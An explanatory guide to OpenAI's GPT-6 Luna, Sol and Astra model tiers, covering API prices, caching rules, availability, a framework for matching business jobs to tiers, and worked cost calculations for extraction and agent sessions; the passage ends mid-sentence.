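# Dividing work among OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Sol and Astra models

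## The three model tiers and their prices

GPT-6 is a family of large language models (programs that take in text and images and produce text) from the American company OpenAI. OpenAI completed the family in September 2026 and sells it in three tiers. Luna is the cheapest, Sol is in the middle and Astra is the most capable. At launch, the same amount of text cost a hundred times as much on Astra as on Luna, so choosing a model for a job depends on budget as well as technical needs. Along with the prices, OpenAI and the press suggested using Luna for routine work and Astra for the hardest work.

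### Basic terms

OpenAI bills by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one. Input is everything the customer sends, including the question, standing instructions, attached documents and the earlier part of the conversation. Output is what the model writes. On every GPT-6 tier, an output token costs five times as much as an input token, so a job that reads a lot and writes little, such as sorting letters, has a very different bill from one that writes whole programs. Cached input is text the model has recently processed and can reuse, such as a long manual that precedes each of a thousand questions. It costs between a twentieth and a tenth of the normal input price.

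OpenAI charges developers by the token when their software sends requests to a model over the internet through the API (application programming interface). Subscribers to ChatGPT, OpenAI's consumer and office product, instead pay a monthly fee for a usage allowance. The prices below are API prices, but they also matter indirectly to subscribers because an allowance goes further on a cheaper model.

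An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a web browser or a code editor and reading the results before the next step. At each step, the model usually receives most of the session so far as input again. An agent can therefore run up a large bill for text it has already processed, and the price of cached input can determine what a long session costs, even though that price looks negligible in a table.

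Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering, and so how many tokens it uses. OpenAI bills the reasoning tokens as output, even though the user sees little of the reasoning. The levels are none, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept every level, whereas GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.1 Sol start at low.

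The cost of a task depends on the effort setting as well as the model tier. Willison (2026), a software developer who asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, compared the results in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*. One drawing with GPT-6.2 Astra cost about 12 cents at high effort, 18 cents at xhigh and 89 cents at max. With GPT-6.2 Sol, the same settings cost about 2, 7 and 14 cents, so Sol at max cost more than Astra at high. These figures come from one drawing per setting, so they are weak evidence about the cost of other work.

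### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2

The names Sol and Luna come from GPT-5.6, which had Sol at the top, Terra in the middle and Luna at the bottom (Latin for sun, earth and moon). OpenAI first showed that generation in a limited preview on June 26, 2026. According to the announcement, which Willison quoted at the time, OpenAI had told the US government about the models beforehand and, at the government's request, began with a small group of trusted partners. The model directory LLM Reference dates the general release of GPT-5.6 Luna to July 9.

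GPT-6 Astra followed on September 3 and became the top model. On September 22 OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which were trained with methods similar to Astra's, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026). There was no GPT-6 Terra. GPT-5.6 Sol had been the flagship over the summer, but GPT-6 Sol was the middle tier, so comparing the generations by name can mislead. Even so, Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, noted that both September models beat their predecessors of the same name on benchmarks, though they remained weaker than Astra.

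The line-up soon changed. GPT-6.1 Sol came out within ten days of the launch, since OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026), dated October 2, already links to its announcement. OpenAI then brought back Terra, which it had left out of the launch, and published the safety documentation for GPT-6.1 Terra, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on October 26, about five weeks after the launch. Terra is designed for visual reasoning, operating computer screens and clear writing, and is priced between Luna and Sol. The family has therefore had four members since late October, but the division of work that OpenAI and the press proposed in September covered three. Terra mainly adds another option for jobs that involve images and screens.

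On November 17 OpenAI replaced the upper two tiers with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the model for everyday work, which is much the same split as before.

Luna has had no such update. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, contained no GPT-6.1 or GPT-6.2 Luna in late November. Its terms for discounted background requests covered GPT-6 Luna alongside GPT-6.1 Terra and the two 6.2 models, so the current range mixes three version numbers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* is out of date and still presents GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as the models to choose. A figure for "Astra" or "Sol" without a version number is of little use, because it may refer to two or three different models.

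### Prices at launch and now

The table gives standard API prices in US dollars per million tokens. "Now" means early December 2026.

| Tier | Version | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Astra | GPT-6 (launch) | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| Astra | GPT-6.2 (now) | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| Sol | GPT-6 (launch) | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 |
| Sol | GPT-6.2 (now) | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
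| Luna | GPT-6 (launch and now) | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's reference page, lists the launch prices for Astra. The current prices for Astra and Sol match those in OpenAI's *Compare models*. Franzen reported the input and output prices of GPT-6 Sol and Luna on launch day.

Two of the cached-input prices are calculated from other figures. In late November OpenAI listed GPT-6 Luna under Flex, a slower service at half the standard rate, with cached input at half a cent per million tokens, so the standard price is one cent. GPT-6 Sol was no longer on the list. Its price of $0.20 is based on the 90% cached-input discount that OpenAI had announced for GPT-5.6 and later models, which makes it the least certain figure in the table. The discount on Sol is 95% from GPT-6.1 Sol onwards.

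At current prices, summarizing a 10,000-token report in 500 tokens costs 10 cents on Astra, 2.5 cents on Sol and 0.125 cents on Luna, not counting any reasoning. For a million such reports, the totals are $100,000, $25,000 and $1,250 respectively.

At launch, Sol cost a fifth as much as Astra, and Luna cost a hundredth as much, for input, cached input and output alike. With GPT-6.2, Sol costs a quarter as much as Astra in all three categories. Luna costs an eightieth as much for fresh input and output, but a fortieth as much for cached input, because OpenAI cut Astra's cached-input price by 60% and left Luna's unchanged. Willison called the cut great news for longer agent sessions. Customers who repeatedly send Astra the same long text benefit most.

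The wide price gap between the best and cheapest models is recent. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists the GPT-5.6 price changes over the summer. In June, Sol cost $5 for input and $30 for output, Terra $2.50 and $15, and Luna $1 and $6, so the best model cost only five times as much as the cheapest. On July 30 OpenAI cut Terra to $2 and $12 and Luna to $0.20 and $1.20. From August 21 it sold Sol at a promotional $4 and $20. Input for the best model then cost 20 times as much as for the cheapest, and with GPT-6 it cost 100 times as much. If the cheapest model was good enough for every job, a customer who used the best model for everything wasted 80% of the money in June and 99% in September.

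The 50% price cut that OpenAI announced with GPT-6 Sol and Luna is correct when measured against the August prices. By Newsroom America's figures, OpenAI halved both of Sol's prices, to $2 for input and $10 for output. It also halved what Luna charges for input, to 10 cents, and cut Luna's output price by 58%, to 50 cents. OpenAI used the phrase "promotional pricing" for both models, although only Sol was on a promotion, which was due to end on November 30. The fall is much steeper when measured against the June prices, with Luna at a tenth of its old input price and a twelfth of its old output price.

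The best available model, however, became more expensive. At $10 and $50, GPT-6 Astra cost two and a half times as much per token as the model it replaced, GPT-5.6 Sol, at its promotional price. GPT-6 Sol, the new middle model, cost the same as GPT-5.6 Terra for input and a sixth less for output. Comparing prices by position in the range therefore gives a different result from comparing them by name. The top price rose, the middle price barely changed and the bottom price fell by half or more.

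OpenAI reports that in several of its evaluations, Astra's estimated cost per task (the total model bill for attempting one task) was lower than that of earlier models, despite its higher price per token, because it used fewer output tokens. If that holds for a customer's own work, the table overstates what Astra costs. The table may also understate the cost of a cheaper model that needs more tokens or several attempts. Special rates for long requests, batches and faster service also affect the final bill.

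According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*, GPT-6.1 Terra costs half as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, or $1 for input, $0.05 for cached input and $5 for output. Terra still costs ten times as much as Luna for uncached input and for output.

### Context limits and availability

The context window is the total amount of text a model can handle in one request, including both input and output. GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output. The window holds about 800,000 English words, using the usual rule of thumb that a token is three quarters of a word. OpenAI gives the same window and output limit for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so length is no reason to choose one over the other. LLM Reference lists identical limits for GPT-5.6 Luna, the predecessor of the current cheapest model.

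Training data ends on April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, May 18 for GPT-6.2 Astra and June 1 for GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of the two current models, therefore has a small advantage on questions about the spring of 2026 when it has no web search.

In ChatGPT, the GPT-6 models are mostly found in Work and Codex rather than in ordinary Chat. ChatGPT Work is a separate mode that can use connected apps and files to do research and produce documents, spreadsheets, presentations and websites, according to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (July 2026). Codex is OpenAI's agent for writing software. Since the summer, one desktop app has combined Work, Codex and Chat.

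OpenAI first released Astra to selected organisations. Its launch announcement promised access within days to the paid ChatGPT plans Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise, to developers through OpenAI's API, and to customers of the cloud services Microsoft Azure and AWS Bedrock. A week later, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* described the model as available in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that Plus subscribers could use a limited amount of Astra, only in Work and Codex. Subscribers to Pro, the most expensive individual plan, could also use it in ordinary Chat, for up to 50 messages a week at $100 a month or 200 a week at $200.

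On launch day, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna to developers through the API and to subscribers in Work and Codex, but not in ordinary Chat, according to Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT's new GPT-6 Sol and Luna models are faster, better*. People without a subscription could use Luna in the ChatGPT desktop app, according to *GPT-6 Sol、Luna 要付費嗎？* (2026) from 免費資源網, a Taiwanese guide to free software. In the previous generation, OpenAI had given free users Terra, the middle model, in Work and Codex.

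The newest versions are available in a similar way. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that both models have been open to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users in Work and Codex since November 17, and to developers through the API. GPT-6 Luna is still sold through the API. Developers need a paid account to use the two 6.2 models, and OpenAI limits the lowest paid level to a million tokens a minute, which a large batch of documents can reach quickly.

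In late November, OpenAI still listed the older GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, with GPT-6 Astra at its original price. Customers whose software requests `gpt-6-astra` by name will keep paying $10 and $50 until someone changes the name in the code.

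## Which jobs go to Luna, Sol and Astra

OpenAI and the press agree on which jobs suit the models at the two ends of the range, but they describe the middle model's jobs differently. OpenAI has also changed its wording several times since June.

### How OpenAI and others describe the split

OpenAI linked the model names to kinds of work before GPT-6 existed. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (June 2026) described Terra as a model for everyday work and Luna only as fast and affordable. OpenAI called the names "durable capability tiers". The July 9 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes GPT-5.6 Sol, then the flagship, as a model for complex work in coding, research, science and several other fields.

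OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, published on September 22, reserves Astra for the most demanding and important projects and offers the two new models for work at other scales, paces and budgets. OpenAI's slogan for developers was "Build with Sol. Scale with Luna." Its ChatGPT release notes recommended Sol for complex coding and Luna for focused, high-volume tasks.

Franzen, writing for VentureBeat on launch day, assigned Sol to complex work that developers and office staff do repeatedly, such as building features, reviewing code, debugging and analyzing data. Franzen assigned Luna to more tightly defined jobs (summarizing, extracting information and answering simple questions) and Astra to projects that combine many parts and kinds of media, and to harder problems in science and mathematics. GitHub, which offers the models in its programming assistant, Copilot, recommends Sol for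 programming that benefits from careful checking in several steps and Luna for smaller, faster tasks in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna now available* (2026).

*OpenAI Publishes Model Guide for GPT-6 Family* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of OpenAI's October guide, assigns the hardest reasoning to GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol is for complex coding, research and computer use (operating websites and desktop programs as a person would). GPT-6 Luna is for focused tasks done in large numbers and everyday, repeated work with a clear goal.

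OpenAI's notes and guide emphasize that Sol's work is complex. Franzen adds that it is repeated, but the guide assigns repeated work to Luna. A weekly analysis of sales data is both complex and repeated, so it would go to Sol by Franzen's description and could go to either Sol or Luna by the guide's.

The word "everyday" doesn't separate the tiers any better. OpenAI used it for Terra in June. In late September, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* applied it to both Luna ("everyday work at scale") and Sol ("important everyday work"), and in November OpenAI kept it for GPT-6.2 Sol. "Complex" described the flagship in July and the middle tier in September, because the name Sol moved down a tier and kept its description.

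### Five features of a job

Users can choose a model by asking how tightly the job is defined, how many of its steps depend on earlier ones, whether someone can easily check the answer, how serious an error would be and how often the job recurs. These questions are easier to answer for a real job than whether it is "complex" or "important".

A job is tightly defined if two competent people with the same instructions and input would give nearly the same answer, as they would when copying the total from an invoice. In a loosely defined job, such as finding out why customers are leaving, the model first has to work out what would count as a good answer, and a stronger model is more likely to get that right. A stronger model helps less with a tightly defined job because whoever wrote the instructions has already made most of the decisions.

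Steps are dependent when each one uses the result of the one before, so an early error spoils everything after it. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake. It completes a 5-step job without error 95% of the time and a 50-step job 61% of the time. For a model that gets each step right 95% of the time, those figures are 77% and 8%. A four-point gap per step therefore becomes a gap of more than 50 points over 50 steps. Agents do better than this when they notice and fix their mistakes, but models also differ in how well they do that. *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Sol* (Popular AI, 2026) lists recovering from mistakes and keeping track of a large project among the best reasons to pay for Astra. Errors don't build up this way in a large batch of separate one-step jobs, such as processing ten thousand invoices, because a mistake on one invoice doesn't affect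 the others.

A cheaper model suits work that a program can check, such as by running tests on code or confirming that a column of figures adds up, because a wrong answer costs only another attempt. Retries can still use up the saving. Popular AI gives the example of a coding task that Astra completes on the first try and GPT-5.6 Sol completes on the third. Astra cost two and a half times as much per token at the time, so three attempts of similar length on Sol cost more than one on Astra. With GPT-6.2, where Astra costs four times as much as Sol, the three Sol attempts would cost less. When only an expert can judge the answer, a stronger model is worth its price if it shortens the review. A reviewer paid $60 an hour who spends five minutes on a summary costs $5, and the model's cost is small by comparison.

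The more an error would cost, the more it makes sense to spend on reliability. Summarizing a 10,000-token report costs about 10 cents more on GPT-6.2 Astra than on GPT-6 Luna. If an unnoticed error costs the company $100, Astra recovers the extra cost by preventing one error in every thousand reports. If an error costs $1, Astra has to prevent one in every ten reports. A company can only learn its real error rates by testing the models on its own work. The cost of an error also depends on the model's permissions, since an agent that can delete files can do more damage than one that can only read them.

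Recurrence is the least straightforward of the five. Running a job a thousand times as often multiplies the savings from a cheap model by a thousand, but it multiplies the errors too, so frequency alone does not favor any tier. It does make preparation more worthwhile. Someone can write precise instructions, build an automatic check and try the cheap model on a few hundred past examples. If that costs $2,000, it makes sense for a million reports, where Luna saves almost $99,000 compared with Astra, but not for ten, where it saves about a dollar. A recurring job can therefore move to a cheaper tier over time, as the company defines it better and finds ways to check it. This partly reconciles Franzen with OpenAI's guide, because the weekly sales analysis may start as complex work for Sol and become repeated work with a clear goal, which suits Luna.

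### Sorting one company's jobs

The table shows which model, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.2 Sol or GPT-6.2 Astra, would get each of eight jobs at an imaginary company that sells heating equipment online and has a call center and a small software team. These are judgments based on the five features, and a trial on the company's own data could show that any of them is wrong.

| Job | Definition | Dependent steps | Cheap check | Cost of an unnoticed error | Frequency | Tier |
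|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract supplier, date and amounts from invoices | Tight | One | Yes | Moderate | Thousands a month | Luna |
| Summarize customer calls | Fairly tight | One | No | Low | Hundreds a day | Luna |
| Review routine code changes | Medium | Several | In part | Moderate | Daily | Sol |
| Write the monthly sales report | Medium | Several | In part | Moderate | Monthly | Sol |
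| Move the customer database to a new system | Medium | Many | In part | High | Once | Astra |
| Find out why one boiler model fails early | Loose | Many | No | High | Once | Astra |
| Update customer records through a website | Tight | Many | Yes | Moderate | Daily | Sol |
| Pick out emails that report a gas leak | Tight | One | No | Very high | 100 a day | Astra |

Invoices are the easiest case because ordinary software can catch most of Luna's errors by checking that the lines add up to the total and that the supplier matches a purchase order. It can then pass doubtful invoices to Sol or a clerk. No simple program can check whether a call summary left out the most important point. Luna is still a sensible choice for summaries, since the recording remains available and a poor summary usually wastes only a few minutes of a colleague's time.

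Code review involves following a change through all the files that depend on it, which fits GitHub's description of Sol. Automated tests and a human colleague catch some of what Sol misses. Luna is also worth trying for this job, because its published coding scores are higher than you would expect from its label. For the sales report, the model has to choose the right tables, account for returned goods and notice when a figure looks wrong, and an early mistake affects the whole report. After a few months, the company could have Sol write a fixed program for the calculations and have Luna write only the commentary.

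The database migration happens only once, so it isn't worth spending days finding the cheapest model that can do it. Counting the rows before and after would reveal missing customers but not an address in the wrong field, which the company might not notice for weeks. Astra is likely to cost much less than repairing the data. With the boiler, nobody knows at the outset whether the answer lies in the warranty claims, the weather or a change of supplier. A plausible but wrong answer could lead the company to replace the wrong part in thousands of homes. Astra is the best of the three for this, but an engineer still needs to check its reasoning.

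Following OpenAI's labels would probably assign the last two jobs to the wrong model. To update a customer record on a website, the agent has to log in, find the right customer, open the right form, change one field and save it, and a mistake along the way can overwrite someone else's record. The labels suggest Luna because this is everyday, repeated work with a clear goal, but at Astra's launch OpenAI advertised that model for tedious tasks of this kind, including online forms and customer records. Sol is a reasonable middle option because a program can compare the records before and after and reverse a wrong change. If the website has an interface that lets software make the update directly, the model only has to extract a name and an address, which Luna can do.

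The gas leak emails are misplaced more dangerously. Every published description of Luna fits the job, which is focused, frequent and clear and takes a single step. But a missed email could lead to a death, and nobody would look at it again until it was too late. For 3,000 emails a month, with 1,000 tokens in each email and 20 in each answer, the bill without reasoning tokens is about $26 on Astra and 33 cents on Luna. Saving $26 a month does not justify even a slight increase in the risk. The company should use Luna only if a careful test shows that it misses no more leaks than Astra. It would be wise to run a plain keyword search as well, whichever model the company uses.

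### Success rates on different kinds of task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers how the company's researchers use coding agents, supports sorting jobs by kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without human help an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems. The estimate was 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

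Task length mattered less than the kind of work. In October, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. That 11-point gap compares with 54 points between the two kinds of work, though the comparison is rough because the two kinds may also differ in length. A company that sorted its jobs only by how long they take an employee would probably miss much of the variation in success.

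Both success rates for the longer tasks had risen steeply since March, from 23% and 13%. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they hand to agents, so the rise may not be due to better models alone. The gap between monitoring and serving code may also reflect which tasks researchers hand over, if they choose easy cases of one and hard cases of the other. The five features plausibly explain the gap, because monitoring is a recurring job with a fairly clear goal, whereas serving code has to fit into a large existing system. But that explanation came after the results, and nobody has tested it against others.

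OpenAI's 25% is an estimate of success without human intervention, so the other 75% can include tasks that an agent finished after a researcher stepped in. Udinmwen (2026), in the TechRadar article *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, calls that 75% a failure rate, which overstates how often the agents failed. A company with similar work may still want to keep a programmer involved, whichever tier it uses.

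OpenAI reports figures for its internal agents as a group and does not compare Luna, Sol and Astra. Zapier, whose software connects office applications, tested Sol on its own. At xhigh effort, GPT-6 Sol scored 33.2% across Zapier's workflow tests but 58% on the operations tasks among them, according to *OpenAI再推两款GPT-6模型*, 李's launch report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The same model at the same setting can therefore be adequate for one department and poor for another.

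The advantage of a more expensive model also varies by task, and it matters more for choosing a tier than either model's success rate alone. In OpenAI's own results, quoted by Popular AI, GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 7 points on a test of operating a computer and by 23 points on a test of business workflows.

### The seller's interest in the categories

OpenAI drew these categories, and it sells all three models. Its launch wording gives customers a reason to overspend, since most people think their own project is important. An important job can also be easy, and if its errors take little effort to catch, it does not need Astra merely because the chief executive will read the result. Agreement from GitHub and the press adds little support for the categories, because GitHub offers the models to its own customers and the press reports appeared on launch day, when journalists had little to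 go on besides OpenAI's announcement.

However, OpenAI's advice sends most jobs away from its most expensive model, which a company wouldn't recommend if it only wanted to raise each customer's bill. OpenAI may have had another motive. 李 notes that demand for Astra had forced OpenAI to temporarily suspend new Pro subscriptions, and suggests that moving frequent work to cheaper models could reduce the load on its infrastructure. If so, the advice would help OpenAI, but that wouldn't make it bad for customers.

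Advice from before the September launch also offers some support. On September 5, when the choice was between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, Popular AI recommended the cheaper model for extraction, summarization, routine coding and automation that is easy to check. It recommended Astra for difficult work and work where mistakes are expensive. Popular AI relied partly on OpenAI's test results, so its view is not fully independent. But its rule starts with the jobs the cheaper model already completes reliably for the customer, so a company can apply it without accepting OpenAI's categories.

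## Working out what a job costs on each tier

OpenAI charges for tokens at four different prices. To work out the bill for a call (one request to a model, plus its answer), a customer first has to sort the tokens into four groups:

> cost of a call = (fresh input × input price + cache writes × write price + cached input × cached-input price + output × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

The model processes both fresh input and cache writes in full, but it stores only cache writes, which later calls can read back as cached input. Each input token belongs to only one of these groups, so you never pay both the input price and the write price for the same token. Output includes reasoning tokens.

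### Caching, long requests and discounts

From GPT-5.6 onwards, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to cache text for at least 30 minutes. According to its price list from late September, that comes to $2.50 per million tokens on GPT-6 Sol, $12.50 on GPT-6 Astra and $0.125 on GPT-6 Luna. The same list gives GPT-6 Sol's cached-input price as $0.20 per million tokens. In early December, OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens to cache text on GPT-6.2 Astra and $2.50 on GPT-6.2 Sol.

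Caching a text adds 25% to the cost of sending it once, and each later use saves 90% (95% on the 6.1 and 6.2 models). Caching saves money on average if the chance of a second use within half an hour is above 28% (0.25 divided by 0.90). Each reuse restarts the half hour. For 2.5 times the input price, OpenAI keeps the text for at least 12 hours, and two later uses recover the extra cost.

By default, OpenAI caches almost all of any prompt of 1,024 tokens or more, including text that nobody will send again. In *Question about GPT-5.6 API cache read/write token billing*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer calls this a hidden and permanent 25% surcharge, and objects that the manual alternative makes programmers predict which text they will need later. The complaint is fair for conversations, but a developer processing separate documents has nothing to predict, and can choose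 "explicit" mode, mark nothing for caching and pay the normal input price.

A model can reuse stored text only if the new request begins with exactly the same tokens. If a date or a customer's name at the top of the instructions changes, nothing after it can be reused, so details that change belong at the end.

When a GPT-6 Astra request contains more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the price of input, cached input and cache writes and raises the price of output by half. The higher prices apply to the whole request, not just the tokens above 272,000. The September price list has the same surcharge for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and OpenAI's October list has it for GPT-6.1 Sol. On GPT-6 Sol, a prompt of 272,000 fresh tokens costs 54 cents and one of 273,000 costs $1.09.

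Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026), a technology blog's report on the launch, recommends splitting long requests and calls the saving a "straight halving", but only the input price halves, while the output price falls by a third. Splitting also doesn't work for a question that depends on comparing one half of the text with the other. Customers who use Codex with a ChatGPT login don't pay the long-request surcharge, and OpenAI doesn't charge for cache writes in Codex either. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 carries the surcharge, because OpenAI's price list from late November has no separate prices for long requests, but the bill for one long test request would show whether it does.

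Customers who can wait pay less. Batch work, which is submitted in bulk and collected later, costs half the standard price, including on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. OpenAI is winding down Flex, its other half-price service. On Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra and both 6.2 models, OpenAI now discounts eligible background requests by 30% if they can wait up to two hours and by 40% if they can wait up to eight. Fast mode costs twice the standard price.

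These options can cancel out the price difference between tiers. GPT-6.2 Sol in Fast mode costs $4 for input and $20 for output, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra in a batch. *OpenAI API pricing in 2026*, a guide from the software vendor eesel AI, gives a similar example from the previous generation, in which the middle model in Fast mode cost twice as much for input as the flagship in a batch.

### Example 1: extracting data from 100,000 documents

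Suppose a company wants to extract the supplier, date and amounts from 100,000 documents, using one call per document. Each call has 5,000 tokens of input and 300 of output, including any reasoning, and the company has turned caching off. The job uses 500 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens. At Luna's prices of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, the input costs $50 and the output costs $15, for a total of $65.

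| Model | Input | Output | Total | Total with default caching | Total in a batch, no caching |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Luna | $50 | $15 | $65 | $77.50 | $32.50 |
| GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6.2 Sol | $1,000 | $300 | $1,300 | $1,550 | $650 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $4,000 | $1,200 | $5,200 | $6,200 | $2,600 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $5,000 | $1,500 | $6,500 | $7,750 | $3,250 |

The default caching column assumes that the documents have nothing in common, so the company pays to store each one and never reads it back. Keeping this default adds 19% to the bill on every model. If 2,000 of the 5,000 tokens are instructions that precede every document, caching only those would cut the total to about $3,680 on GPT-6.2 Astra and about $47 on Luna.

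Processing a large job at the batch discount can take a new customer longer, because OpenAI limits how many tokens can be in the batch queue at once. At the lowest paid level, the limit for GPT-6 Astra is 3 million tokens, or about 600 of these documents. At the next level, it is 200 million tokens.

### Example 2: an agent that makes 40 calls

Suppose an agent makes 40 calls, and the model writes 1,000 tokens in each. The first call has 20,000 tokens of input, covering the agent's instructions, tool descriptions and the task. Each later call has 3,000 more input tokens than the one before, 1,000 from the model's last answer and 2,000 from a tool result.

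The input adds up as follows:

> 40 × 20,000 + 3,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 39) = 800,000 + 2,340,000 = 3,140,000 tokens

The output is 40,000 tokens. Without caching, GPT-6 Sol costs 3.14 × $2 for input and 0.04 × $10 for output, which makes $6.68.

Only 137,000 of those 3.14 million input tokens are new. The first call writes 20,000 tokens to the cache, and each of the other 39 calls writes 3,000. The calls read the remaining 3,003,000 tokens from the cache, at the cached price.

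| | Tokens | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cache writes | 137,000 | $0.017 | $0.34 | $0.34 | $1.37 |
| Cached input | 3,003,000 | $0.030 | $0.60 | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| Output | 40,000 | $0.020 | $0.40 | $0.40 | $1.60 |
| Total with caching | | $0.067 | $1.34 | $1.04 | $4.17 |
| Total without caching | | $0.33 | $6.68 | $6.68 | $26.72 |

Caching saves about 80% on GPT-6 Sol and 84% on GPT-6.2 Astra. Running this agent on Sol without caching costs more than running it on GPT-6.2 Astra with caching. The same session costs $6.72 on the older GPT-6 Astra with caching, so moving to GPT-6.2 Astra reduces the bill by 38%, although its input and output prices are only 20% lower.

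The example assumes that 96% of the model's input is read from the cache. OpenAI reports more than 90% for one agent built the way it recommends. At 90%, with the rest written to the cache again, the session would cost $1.75 on GPT-6 Sol and $5.87 on GPT-6.2 Astra.

Two ordinary mistakes cost more than that. The first is putting text in the request's separate "instructions" field. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI places this field after the rest of the input, where it can't be cached, and charges the full input price for it on every call. If 10,000 of the agent's first 20,000 tokens are in that field, the Astra session costs $7.12 instead of $4.17. Moving the text into a developer message at the start of the input avoids this. The second mistake is leaving a session idle until the cached text expires. If that happens just before the 30th call, storing the text again adds about a dollar on GPT-6.2 Astra.

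The cost of a session also grows faster than the number of calls, because each new call repeats a longer history. On GPT-6 Sol with caching, the session costs $3.61 with 80 calls, 2.7 times as much as with 40. The 86th call would be the first to exceed 272,000 input tokens, which would raise the cost per call from about 7 cents to about 14.

An agent can limit this growth by replacing the history with a summary. Suppose it does so after 20 calls and returns to 20,000 tokens of input. On GPT-6.2 Astra, this would save $9.60 without caching but only about 30 cents with it, minus the cost of the summary. A summary also loses detail, so cost alone is a poor reason to compress a session of this length.

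Tools have their own fees. OpenAI charges a cent for each web search, plus the normal token price for the text the search returns, so for an agent on Luna, ten searches cost more than the 40 calls in the example.

### How reasoning effort changes the comparison

Newer reasoning models use far more tokens on long agent tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). A cheaper model can lose its price advantage if it runs at a higher effort setting than a more expensive one. For example, if GPT-6.2 Sol at a high setting uses 30,000 output tokens to answer a difficult 2,000-token question, and GPT-6.2 Astra at a lower setting uses 6,000, Sol costs 30.4 cents and Astra costs 25.6 cents. When output makes up nearly the whole bill, as it does here, Sol costs more than Astra once it uses more than four times as many output tokens.

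When a job has a lot of input, the cheaper model can write much more than the expensive one before it costs as much. In the agent example with caching, Sol could write almost nine times as much as Astra before it cost more, provided the extra reasoning did not become input for later calls. In the extraction example, it could write 14 times as much. Luna would have to write 25,000 tokens per document, against Sol's 300, to cost as much as Sol. Higher effort can therefore quite easily make Sol cost more than Astra, but Luna would cost more than Sol only in an extreme case.

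There is some evidence of both outcomes in practice. Sol cost more than Astra in one case among Willison's pelican drawings. Willison also reported in September that Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra cost about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on its coding tests, with both at max. Astra's tokens cost two and a half times as much, so it must have used about 40% as many if the mix of input and output was similar. Luna, however, stayed cheap. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that Luna at higher effort matched GPT-5.6 Sol's factual accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

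If an agent changes the main effort setting partway through a session, this can alter hidden instructions at the start of the prompt and make the cached text unusable. OpenAI lets developers add the change at the end of the conversation instead.

### From the cost of a call to the cost of a usable result

A cheap answer that someone has to throw away is not cheap. The acceptance rate is the share of a model's answers that pass whatever check the customer applies, whether that is a program or a person. If half the answers pass, the customer pays for two attempts, on average, to get one usable result:

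> cost per accepted result = (cost of call + cost of review) ÷ acceptance rate

In the extraction example, a call costs 0.065 cents on Luna and 1.3 cents on Sol. If an automatic check is free and accepts every answer from Sol, Luna would cost more than Sol only if the check rejected more than 95% of Luna's answers.

Human review can greatly narrow the difference in cost between tiers. Suppose a clerk paid $60 an hour spends 30 seconds on each document, which costs 50 cents, and accepts 90% of Luna's answers, 95% of Sol's and 97% of GPT-6.2 Astra's. Each accepted result then costs 55.6 cents with Luna, 54 cents with Sol and 56.9 cents with Astra. A call to Astra costs 80 times as much as a call to Luna, but an accepted result costs only about a cent more. These acceptance rates are invented, and slightly different ones could make another model the cheapest.

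The same calculation gives the acceptance rate above which GPT-6.2 Sol is cheaper than GPT-6.2 Astra in the agent example. If a reviewer accepts 90% of Astra's sessions and reviewing costs nothing, that threshold is 23%. It rises to 59% if each review costs $5, and to 78% if each costs $20.

Some wrong answers pass the check, and the customer pays for those later:

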